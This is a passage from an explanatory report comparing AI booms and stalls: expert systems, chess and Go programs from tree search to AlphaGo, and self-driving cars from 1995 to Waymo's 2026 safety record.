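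Expert systems worked for stable, narrow tasks, and some of their techniques are still useful. But investors in the 1980s hoped that hand-written knowledge would keep accumulating until programs could do the work of many kinds of professional. That did not happen, and the absorption of expert-system techniques into databases did not achieve that goal.

### Comparisons with the language-model boom

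Senator describes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, a gradual adjustment to realistic expectations, or success that transforms the world. The expert systems boom ended in disillusionment, and Senator hopes that language models will avoid this through more careful claims. Senator also notes that the present boom is much larger. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, more than 80 times the inflation-adjusted 1985 figure for expert systems, although the 2024 figure covers all of AI.

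The comparison is most useful as a warning about business. Vendors of general tools can lose out to companies that sell finished products, and makers of specialised hardware can be overtaken by competitors serving a larger market. The hardware situation is very different today, because specialised chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and already have the mass market that Symbolics lacked. Senator also cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, but that figure is not comparable with Gill's, which covers systems already listed as commercial applications.

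The comparison is much weaker evidence of a coming technical stall. Senator explicitly leaves aside the debate over whether language models' technical limitations can be overcome. Expert systems stalled because writing down knowledge took too much work, whereas language models learn theirs from text, though what they learn is less reliable than what a careful expert would write. Wilson uses the 1980s to warn researchers against raising unrealistic expectations, but considers it hard to say whether the conditions behind that AI winter exist today.

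### Why the approach did not recover

Researchers tried to rescue hand-written knowledge. Around 1990 many turned to case-based reasoning, in which a program finds a similar past case and adapts its solution, though many applications skipped the adaptation step. Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to overcome the brittleness of expert systems by writing down common sense. Over the following decades its staff spent more than 1,000 person-years and entered over 20 million statements, but it never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had hoped for.

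The other response was to have programs learn their knowledge from data, which removed both the main cost and the reason to return to the old method. Paul Harmon, who edited a trade newsletter on expert systems during the boom, recalls in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?* (2017) that most AI researchers had moved on from rules by the end of the 1980s, towards approaches that seemed better able to learn. Senator's count of conference papers shows the same split between research and practice. Deployed systems with "expert" or "knowledge" in their titles kept appearing at the applications conference into the mid-1990s, while "expert systems" disappeared from titles at the main research conference.

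Because so few researchers stayed, nobody can be sure how far the method could have gone. Expert systems also never had a shared benchmark, so their stall is harder to date than the one in speech recognition. The early run is usually said to have ended in 1987, when the Lisp machine market collapsed and XCON's maintenance problems were in print. The method may have levelled off sooner. In 1984 two leading AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, argued that the systems then on sale relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

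Expert systems are the clearest dead end of the six cases. On the usual dating, their early progress lasted from 1965 to about 1987, and they have been stalled for the 39 years since.

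## Chess and Go programs

While companies were buying and abandoning expert systems, chess programs got stronger almost every year. Programs for Go, an East Asian board game, stayed weak for decades and then went from strong amateur to superhuman in about two years. Researchers used the same basic method for both games on the same generations of computers, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment, but IBM backed a chess team while individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs.

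### Simon's forecast and the chess record

Herbert Simon made his chess forecast at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". Their optimism rested on a chess program they had helped to write. A chess player who had read about the program laughed at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess", as quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

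In May 1997, almost 30 years after Simon's deadline, the purpose-built IBM computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ under standard tournament time limits.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the game points between them, which is 57% for a 50-point rating lead and 76% for a 200-point lead.

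The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), part of a wider study of technological jumps, examined the association's top rating for each year from 1984 to 2018. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. It came when a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved to faster computers.

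A search for jumps would not detect a stall, so the average rate of progress matters too. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Progress had been smooth since the 1960s except in the final five years, when almost all of the gain came in the 2008 jump and ratings then stayed flat until 2013.

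Five flat years is just long enough to count as a stall, but they followed a four-year jump, so ratings ended up close to the old trend. The rating lists were also unreliable in this period. On one, all the leading programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, presumably because the organisers changed their method. Progress in chess therefore fell short of the forecast but did not clearly stall.

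The trend in ratings was a much better guide than Simon's intuition. The best programs were rated about 2,000 in 1980, and Kasparov was rated about 2,800 in 1997. At 50 points a year, programs would have closed that gap in 1996. At 40 points a year, a 1994 estimate of the average since 1960, they would have closed it in 2000. Both rates were calculated in hindsight, and computer ratings don't match human ones exactly, but someone extending the trend in 1980 could have come within a few years of the right date.

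### Tree search with pruning

A chess program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position with a formula called an evaluation function. The simplest version adds up the program's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 1 for a pawn) and subtracts the opponent's. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax.

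Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program skip most of the search without changing the result. Suppose the program has fully examined move A and found that the opponent's best reply leaves it one pawn ahead, a score of +1. It then examines move B, and in the first reply it checks, it loses a knight, a score of −3. Since the opponent could choose that reply, B is worth at most −3, which is worse than A, so the program can drop B without checking the other replies.

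With b legal moves in each position, a full search to depth d covers about b^d positions. With pruning, a program that examines the best moves first needs only on the order of b^(d/2). Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so pruning can cut a six-move search from 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000.

Each extra move of depth then multiplies the work, on average, by the square root of b, the number of legal moves. That is about 6 for chess and about 16 for Go, which has around 250 legal moves. If computing power doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes about five years and a sixteenfold increase takes eight. Thirty years of this growth would add almost six moves of depth in chess and fewer than four in Go.

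In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested versions of it that differed only in search depth against each other. Each extra move of depth added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. One extra move every five years would add about 40 points a year, which would explain most of the measured progress. But software clearly mattered too. On equal hardware, a later version of Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the version that led the field in 2006. Grace attributes roughly half of the long-run gain to hardware, though the estimates are noisy.

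### Why Go was harder

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. The difference in rank is roughly the number of extra stones, called a handicap, that the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

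The larger number of legal moves explains only part of Go's slower progress, since eight years per extra move of search depth is not dramatically worse than five. A Go game is also about twice as long as a chess game, so each extra move of depth covers a smaller share of it. The bigger obstacle was that nobody had a fast, accurate way to judge a position. Counting pieces works well in chess, but in Go one player's lead in territory is often offset by the other's better strategic position. A stone placed at the start can also decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012), the best evaluation functions judged positions at a beginner's level. Searching deeper with such a function only gives the program more positions to misjudge.

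In 1965, I. J. Good correctly predicted that Go would be harder to program than chess, because he thought its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious" and depended more on judgement.

The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* traces slow progress in computer Go. Albert Zobrist's 1968 program, probably the first, could just beat a beginner. In 1973 Jon Diamond wrote one that probably introduced alpha-beta search to Go, and it played at about 20 to 25 kyu. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, with more than $1 million for a win without a handicap. When the contest ended in the early 2000s, no program had won with a handicap of fewer than 11 stones.

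Even that result overstated the programs' strength, because players who knew the programs' weaknesses could do much better. In 1998, very strong players were still winning after giving programs 25 to 30 stones, a handicap few humans would accept.

Lack of effort does not fully explain the slow progress in Go. By about 2002, according to the ICGA Journal, more than 50 programs had entered tournaments, over a dozen doctoral theses had covered the subject, and Japan's Fifth Generation project had included a Go program. The best programs still played at an intermediate amateur level. Just before the method changed in 2006, the strongest ranked about 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. This was a gain of 14 to 19 ranks over Diamond's program in more than three decades, or about half a rank a year. Faster processors had stopped helping because the leading programs had no good way to use them.

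### Monte Carlo tree search

The new method avoided the evaluation problem by playing games to the end, when scoring is easy. To judge a position, the program plays the game out many times, choosing random or nearly random moves for both sides, and records who wins each time. If Black wins 70% of these "playouts", the position is probably good for Black.

Monte Carlo tree search combines playouts with a tree that the program builds as it goes. The version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 repeats four steps:

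1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of W/N + C√(ln T / N). Here N is how often the program has tried the move, W is how many of those tries it won, T is the total number of tries from that position, and C is a constant.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, play the rest of the game at random.
3. Add the result to the record of every move on the path.
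4. Add the new position to the tree.

The first part of the formula favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the program has made 100 tries from a position. It tried move A 80 times and won 60%, and it tried move B 20 times and won 50%. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next. If B keeps winning only half its games, its bonus shrinks, and after about 20 more tries the program returns to A. The program therefore spends most of its tries on promising moves, but it also retries good moves that did badly at first.

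The basic method needed refinements to play well. MoGo, a program from a French team, replaced purely random moves in its playouts with moves that matched expert patterns. It also used each playout to update its estimates of many moves, on the assumption that a good move often stays good a few turns later.

More computing power now reliably made programs stronger, because it let them run more playouts. MoGo could split its work across 800 processor cores of a supercomputer. In tests on several programs, each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points, though the gains shrank as the programs got stronger.

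By 2008 MoGo had beaten a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and the professional estimated MoGo's strength at 2 to 3 amateur dan. Another program, Zen, reached 3 dan on KGS in 2010. In 2012 it reached 6 dan in fast games and beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap. Programs had gained about 11 ranks in six years, more than three times the earlier rate.

Progress then slowed. Zen beat another professional with a three-stone handicap in 2013, but in 2015 the best commercial programs still ranked at 6 dan. Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015 each played a match against the German champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. Both programs won the first game but lost the match.

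### How AlphaGo worked

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep neural networks, of the kind that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, to tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main networks, both of which take the board as a 19 by 19 image.

The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games on KGS, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time, up from the previous best of 44%. A copy then played against older versions of itself, and the training adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

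The value network gave Go programs a quick way to estimate the chance of winning from a position, which they had lacked. DeepMind's first attempt memorised the results of its training games, because consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million new games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. One calculation by the resulting network was almost as accurate as averaging full playouts by the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

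During a game, AlphaGo ran a version of Monte Carlo tree search that used its policy and value networks. It chose moves by their average result plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is how often AlphaGo had tried it. A move with a probability of 40% keeps a larger bonus than an untried move with 1% until AlphaGo has tried it 39 times. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. It then played the move it had tried most often. This search examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

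In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games, played without a handicap, against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. Fan won two of their five faster informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. In 2017 another version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and earlier programs, giving each earlier program the best hardware it could use. Fan Hui's rating on the tournament's rating scale was 2,908.

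| Program | Processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo, from before Monte Carlo tree search | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one GPU | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

The largest AlphaGo version in the table, with 176 GPUs, was 1,211 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about five amateur ranks at 230 points per rank. With a single GPU, AlphaGo's lead was only 252 points, or about one rank, so about four-fifths of the gap came from extra hardware. This comparison somewhat understates the new method, though, because AlphaGo's networks made the 176 GPUs useful, and Crazy Stone could not have used them.

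AlphaGo also looks less sudden when compared with the earlier trend. Grace estimated that Go programs had gained about one rank a year over three decades. At that rate, a program at 6 dan in March 2012 would have gained three or four ranks by October 2015. AlphaGo was four to five ranks above 6 dan, depending on its hardware, so it was at most about two years ahead. At the faster rate of 2006 to 2012, it would have been slightly behind that trend. Other groups were also making progress with neural networks. Facebook's program, built by a much smaller team, gained two or three ranks in the months before DeepMind announced its result.

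Later versions are harder to fit to any trend. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives a rating of 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017. That gain of 1,446 points in 19 months equals about six ranks, although ranks are a rough guide so far above human level.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without any human games. It used one network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. A search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

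More hardware during play cannot explain this gain, because AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48. But AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days of training, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

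AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was close to the trend for Go programs, given its hardware and the slow years after 2012, but progress over the next two years jumped above it.

### Compute and forecasts

Chess and Go programmers had the same improving computers, but for decades only the chess programmers benefited much from them. Faster chips let chess programs search deeper, and deeper search improved their play because counting pieces was a good enough way to judge a position. Go had no comparable way to judge positions, so faster chips helped little until programs began using playouts, which are simulated games played to the end. Growing compute is therefore good evidence of continued progress only where an existing method can turn it into better results.

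Forecasters were too optimistic about chess and too pessimistic about Go. Herbert Simon's prediction for chess was about 30 years too early. Even in 2014 or 2015, many experts thought a Go program was at least a decade away from beating a professional without a handicap, though not all experts agreed and nobody had surveyed the field carefully.

Extending the trend worked better, as long as the method stayed the same. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from recent results and expected superhuman play in about four years, which was only a year or two early. But in 2005, programs were at 6 kyu and gaining half a rank a year. On that trend, they would have reached 9 dan, the top of the KGS scale, in about 2033. That estimate would have been about 16 years too late because the method changed in 2006.

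### Dates for each game

It is unclear whether Go programs stalled before 2006. They improved over the whole period, but unevenly. In the Ing contest, the handicap they needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three years. Progress may have nearly stalled between the late 1990s and 2006, but there is too little evidence to give firm dates. The flat period from 2012 to 2015 was too short to count as a stall.

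| Game | Period | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1960s to 2008 | Steady, with a win over the world champion in 1997 |
| Chess | 2008 to 2013 | One four-year jump, then flat |
| Chess | 2013 to 2018 | Rising again |
| Go | 1968 to 2006 | Slow, from beginner to about 6 kyu, with a possible stall at the end |
| Go | 2006 to 2012 | Fast, from 6 kyu to 6 dan, through Monte Carlo tree search |
| Go | 2012 to 2015 | Nearly flat on the KGS scale |
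| Go | 2015 to 2017 | From strong amateur to superhuman, through neural networks |

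## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to meet a much stricter standard than a chess program before it is useful, because its mistakes can kill people. By 1995, cars could steer themselves for most of a long motorway journey. The public could not book a ride with nobody at the wheel until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area, and such rides are still unavailable in most of the world.

### The long drives of 1995

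Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, had worked since the 1980s on cars that steer by camera. In November 1995 his team's Mercedes, VaMP, drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, more than 1,600 km. Its software found edges in black-and-white images and used them to control steering and speed. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the car covered more than 100 km without interruption five times, and its longest stretch was about 160 km. It rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the centre of its lane. It changed lanes more than 400 times, but only when the safety driver told it to, because its cameras did not cover the road behind.

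A few months earlier, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the way. According to Crowe and Jochem's *Back to the Future* (2015), the hardware and software cost under $20,000. Pomerleau had previously steered with a neural network called ALVINN, but its training speed and performance limited him. In early 1995 he replaced it with RALPH, a program that found the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and stains. RALPH only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *No Hands Across America!*).

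Pomerleau recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, but in 2015 he thought it was still five or ten years away. That year a car built by the supplier Delphi drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York.

The rise from 98.2% to 99% in twenty years is weak evidence of a stall. Delphi's car did the driving, not just the steering, and the share of miles driven is a poor measure of progress because the few remaining miles contain most of the difficulty. In the US cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, a human-driven vehicle is in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. VaMP's longest uninterrupted stretch was about 100 miles, or about 1/2,650 of that distance. If the distance between failures doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 23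 years. This comparison overstates the gap, since many interventions prevent only minor problems, such as a wobble, but it shows how a car can drive 98% of a journey and still be decades from driving alone.

### The DARPA races

Research continued after 1995, but there was no common test until DARPA held three races with cash prizes, in which vehicles had to drive without human intervention.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers |
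|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | About 150 miles of desert | 15 | None, with a best distance of 7.3 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 |
| November 2007 | 60 miles in a mock town with traffic | 11 | 6 |

All but one of the 2005 finalists went further than the best vehicle of 2004, 18 months earlier. Stanford's winning car, Stanley, took 6 hours and 53 minutes, according to DARPA (2014). Its lasers could measure the ground only a short way ahead. Its software used the ground they had already checked to learn what drivable ground looked like, then searched the camera image for similar ground further away.

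The desert races were much easier than ordinary driving. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2015) points out that the organisers had paused the Carnegie Mellon vehicle that Stanley overtook. In 2007 the cars had to keep their lanes, take turns at junctions and deal with moving traffic. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, averaged about 14 miles per hour.

Google started its own project in 2009 and hired several veterans of the races. The project became Waymo in 2016 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

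### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

With large companies now involved, executives began to give dates.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, hoped his son would not need a driving licence at 16, around 2020 | By 2019 Urmson expected the change to take 30 to 50 years |
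| Early 2016 | An AI researcher bet at even odds on driverless ride services in ten US cities by July 2023 | Lost, as Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford pulled out of its self-driving partner, Argo AI, which closed in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |
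| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless service at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
| April 2019 | Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in June 2025 |

Most of these people were raising money, recruiting or selling cars, which gave them reasons to be optimistic. The researcher who made the bet was doing none of these, but his prediction was still about three years early. Outsiders were often more sceptical. Brooks, a roboticist, recounts that neither he nor the investor Kai-Fu Lee believed a million Tesla robotaxis would be running in 2020.

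The journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a more careful bet in 2010. Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. They staked $500 on whether, on her sixteenth birthday in 2026, someone without a licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia and sleep until arrival. The terms, recorded in The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), required a commercially available car or taxi and ruled out remote guidance. Lee expected such cars in the 2030s. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that he won the bet when it came due in March.

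Lee's win is weaker evidence about the technology than it might seem. His main arguments, as National Review quoted them, were that juries would punish manufacturers harder than drivers and that timid regulators would delay approval past 2026. The bet depended on technical ability, legality and coverage of one particular route, so Avent could lose it while driverless taxis were carrying passengers in other cities. In a stricter bet that is still open, described in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, codinghorror has wagered $10,000 that cars able to drive themselves under all conditions will not be available in major US cities by January 2030.

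### A death, a lost permit and the closures

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and the safety driver was watching a video. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

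On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car should move out of traffic. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the incident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

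Other companies ran out of money or gave up. The trucking firm Starsky Robotics closed in 2020, Argo AI in 2022 and Ghost Autonomy in 2024. Like the AI winters, these closures are evidence about funding, not necessarily about technical progress, and Waymo's service grew throughout this period.

### Why rare events are so hard

Both accidents involved situations that a driver might never meet in a lifetime. A fleet meets such situations regularly, and there are too many kinds for engineers to list in advance. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but cars often requested confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stopped cars blocked junctions.

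Rare events are also hard to measure. In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Suppose a self-driving system is exactly as dangerous as the average driver. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ.
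2. To be 95% confident that the system is safer than that, n must be large enough to make such a lucky run only 5% likely, so (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or about 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which is 275 million miles.

Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet with no injuries could show that its injury rate is below the human one in about four million miles.

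Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove a system's safety before release. Google's cars drove themselves 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Even a perfect system would therefore have remained unproven for years, so any company that wanted strong evidence before deployment could not have avoided some of the delay.

### What disengagement reports measured

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, the occasions when the software fails or the driver takes over for safety. For years, journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Waymo's figure rose from about 1,200 in 2015 to 5,100 in 2016, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. It fell to about 8,000 in 2021 and was about 17,000 in both 2022 and 2023.

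These numbers are a seriously flawed measure of performance, so the almost fourfold decline in a single year and the small improvement between 2018 and 2023 may not reflect how well the cars drove. Each company decides which takeovers count as safety-related. A company can raise its figure by driving on easy roads, and will lower it by trying new software on harder streets, as Waymo probably did when it expanded testing in San Francisco in 2021. Most importantly, a car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over, so the most reliable cars drop out of the count once they can operate without one.

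The reports therefore cannot show that performance stalled. The early improvement is probably real, because a 25-fold gain is too large to come only from choosing easier roads. The figures after 2020 are nearly useless for judging Waymo, because by then its best cars were carrying passengers without safety drivers in Arizona.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Driverless miles and crash rates are better measures, and records of both go back far enough to compare over time. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver early that year, with two collisions of a kind normally reported to the police. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, about 100 million of them in the previous six months.

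US regulators require companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars, including minor ones. Waymo compares its reports with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. The table covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The actual and expected crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

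| Type of crash | Waymo, approximate | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury reported | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The figures count every such crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell most, with 15 against an expected 404. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, of which Waymo had only 48% fewer than expected. Many of these are probably human drivers running into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

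Waymo's staff did most of this analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports and the company's mileage are public. Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers use the same method. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A separate study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The comparison with newer cars matters because Waymo's fleet is young and well maintained, while the police-based benchmark includes old cars.

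The benchmark has other weaknesses. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would be harder to beat. It does not adjust for time of day and leaves out freeways and snow. For injuries, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. None of these seems large enough to explain an 82% gap, though together they could narrow it noticeably.

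The evidence on deaths is less certain. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025, both after a human driver or rider ran into one. That difference is too small to be evidence that the death rates differ. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once over the miles of all vehicles, while a fleet's record includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars. The much larger sample of serious injuries is better evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver in these cities.

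Waymo's ridership also grew, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). The company operated in 14 cities in September 2026, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore.

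Growth in California, its largest market, has been bumpier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the state regulator's data:

- Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier.
- Rides over the whole third quarter fell 3% from the second, partly because the company had stopped using freeways for more than two months.
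- Almost 48% of the miles in that quarter carried no passenger, up from 41%.
- Collisions, counting any contact however slight, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters of data.
- Remote staff helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

The last figure shows that the "driverless" service still depends on people, although remote staff mostly answer questions about a confusing scene and leave the driving to the software. The service would also fail to meet the terms of the 2010 bet if their help counts as guidance over the air.

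### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla relies mainly on cameras and avoids the detailed maps and laser sensors that Waymo uses. If this works, Tesla could expand much faster than Waymo, since millions of its cars are already on the road. In June 2025 it launched a ride service in Austin for invited passengers, with an employee in each car. A prediction market did not count the launch because its rules excluded services limited to invited testers (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Tesla began running some cars in Austin without the employee. Its best-known safety statistics come from cars with a person ready to take over, so they are weak evidence of how safely its software would drive alone.

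China's largest robotaxi operator is Baidu's Apollo Go, which reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of more than 250,000 a week that October. Waymo had reached 250,000 a week six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in China and have services in the Middle East. With several companies running such fleets, Waymo's progress is unlikely to depend on its own unusual skill or money. The Chinese companies' safety is harder to judge because they publish much less about their crashes than Waymo does.

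### Stall, delay or slow progress

The strongest case for a stall is the period from 1995 to 2004, but the evidence is too thin to confirm one or rule it out. In 1995 two teams crossed countries with little human help, yet in 2004 the best vehicle in DARPA's first race travelled only 7.3 miles. However, driving off-road with nobody on board is much harder than keeping to a motorway lane, and no one repeated the 1995 drives often enough to show whether that ability had levelled off. Few groups were working on the problem. Jochem remembers only two in the world in 1995, his own and one at a German university.

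Self-driving cars improved from 2016 to 2020, another period that might be counted as a stall because forecasts proved wrong, a test car killed a pedestrian, and nobody offered the public a driverless ride. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose about sixfold, and the gain would still be threefold if half of it came from easier roads. Companies did not deploy the cars because errors were still too frequent to meet the very high standard for removing the safety driver.

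Several of the failed forecasts have since come true in a weaker form, which supports the "delay" view. Ordinary people in more than ten US cities can hail a driverless car, three years after the 2016 bet expired and nine after Brin's deadline. The "delay" view fits the forecasts well, but it suggests that progress stopped for a while and then resumed on schedule, which is not what the measurements show.

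Slow, fairly steady progress best describes self-driving cars. They went from 100 miles without help in 1995 to thousands of miles between takeovers by 2016, and to hundreds of millions of miles without anyone at the wheel by 2026. Waymo's injury crash rate was 80% lower than human drivers' over 7.1 million miles in its first study, and 82% lower over 271 million. This small change is weak evidence of a plateau, because Waymo moved into harder cities over that time, and so many of the remaining crashes are probably other people's fault that there is limited room to improve. The reduction in serious-injury crashes did grow, from 85% over 56.7 million miles to 95%.

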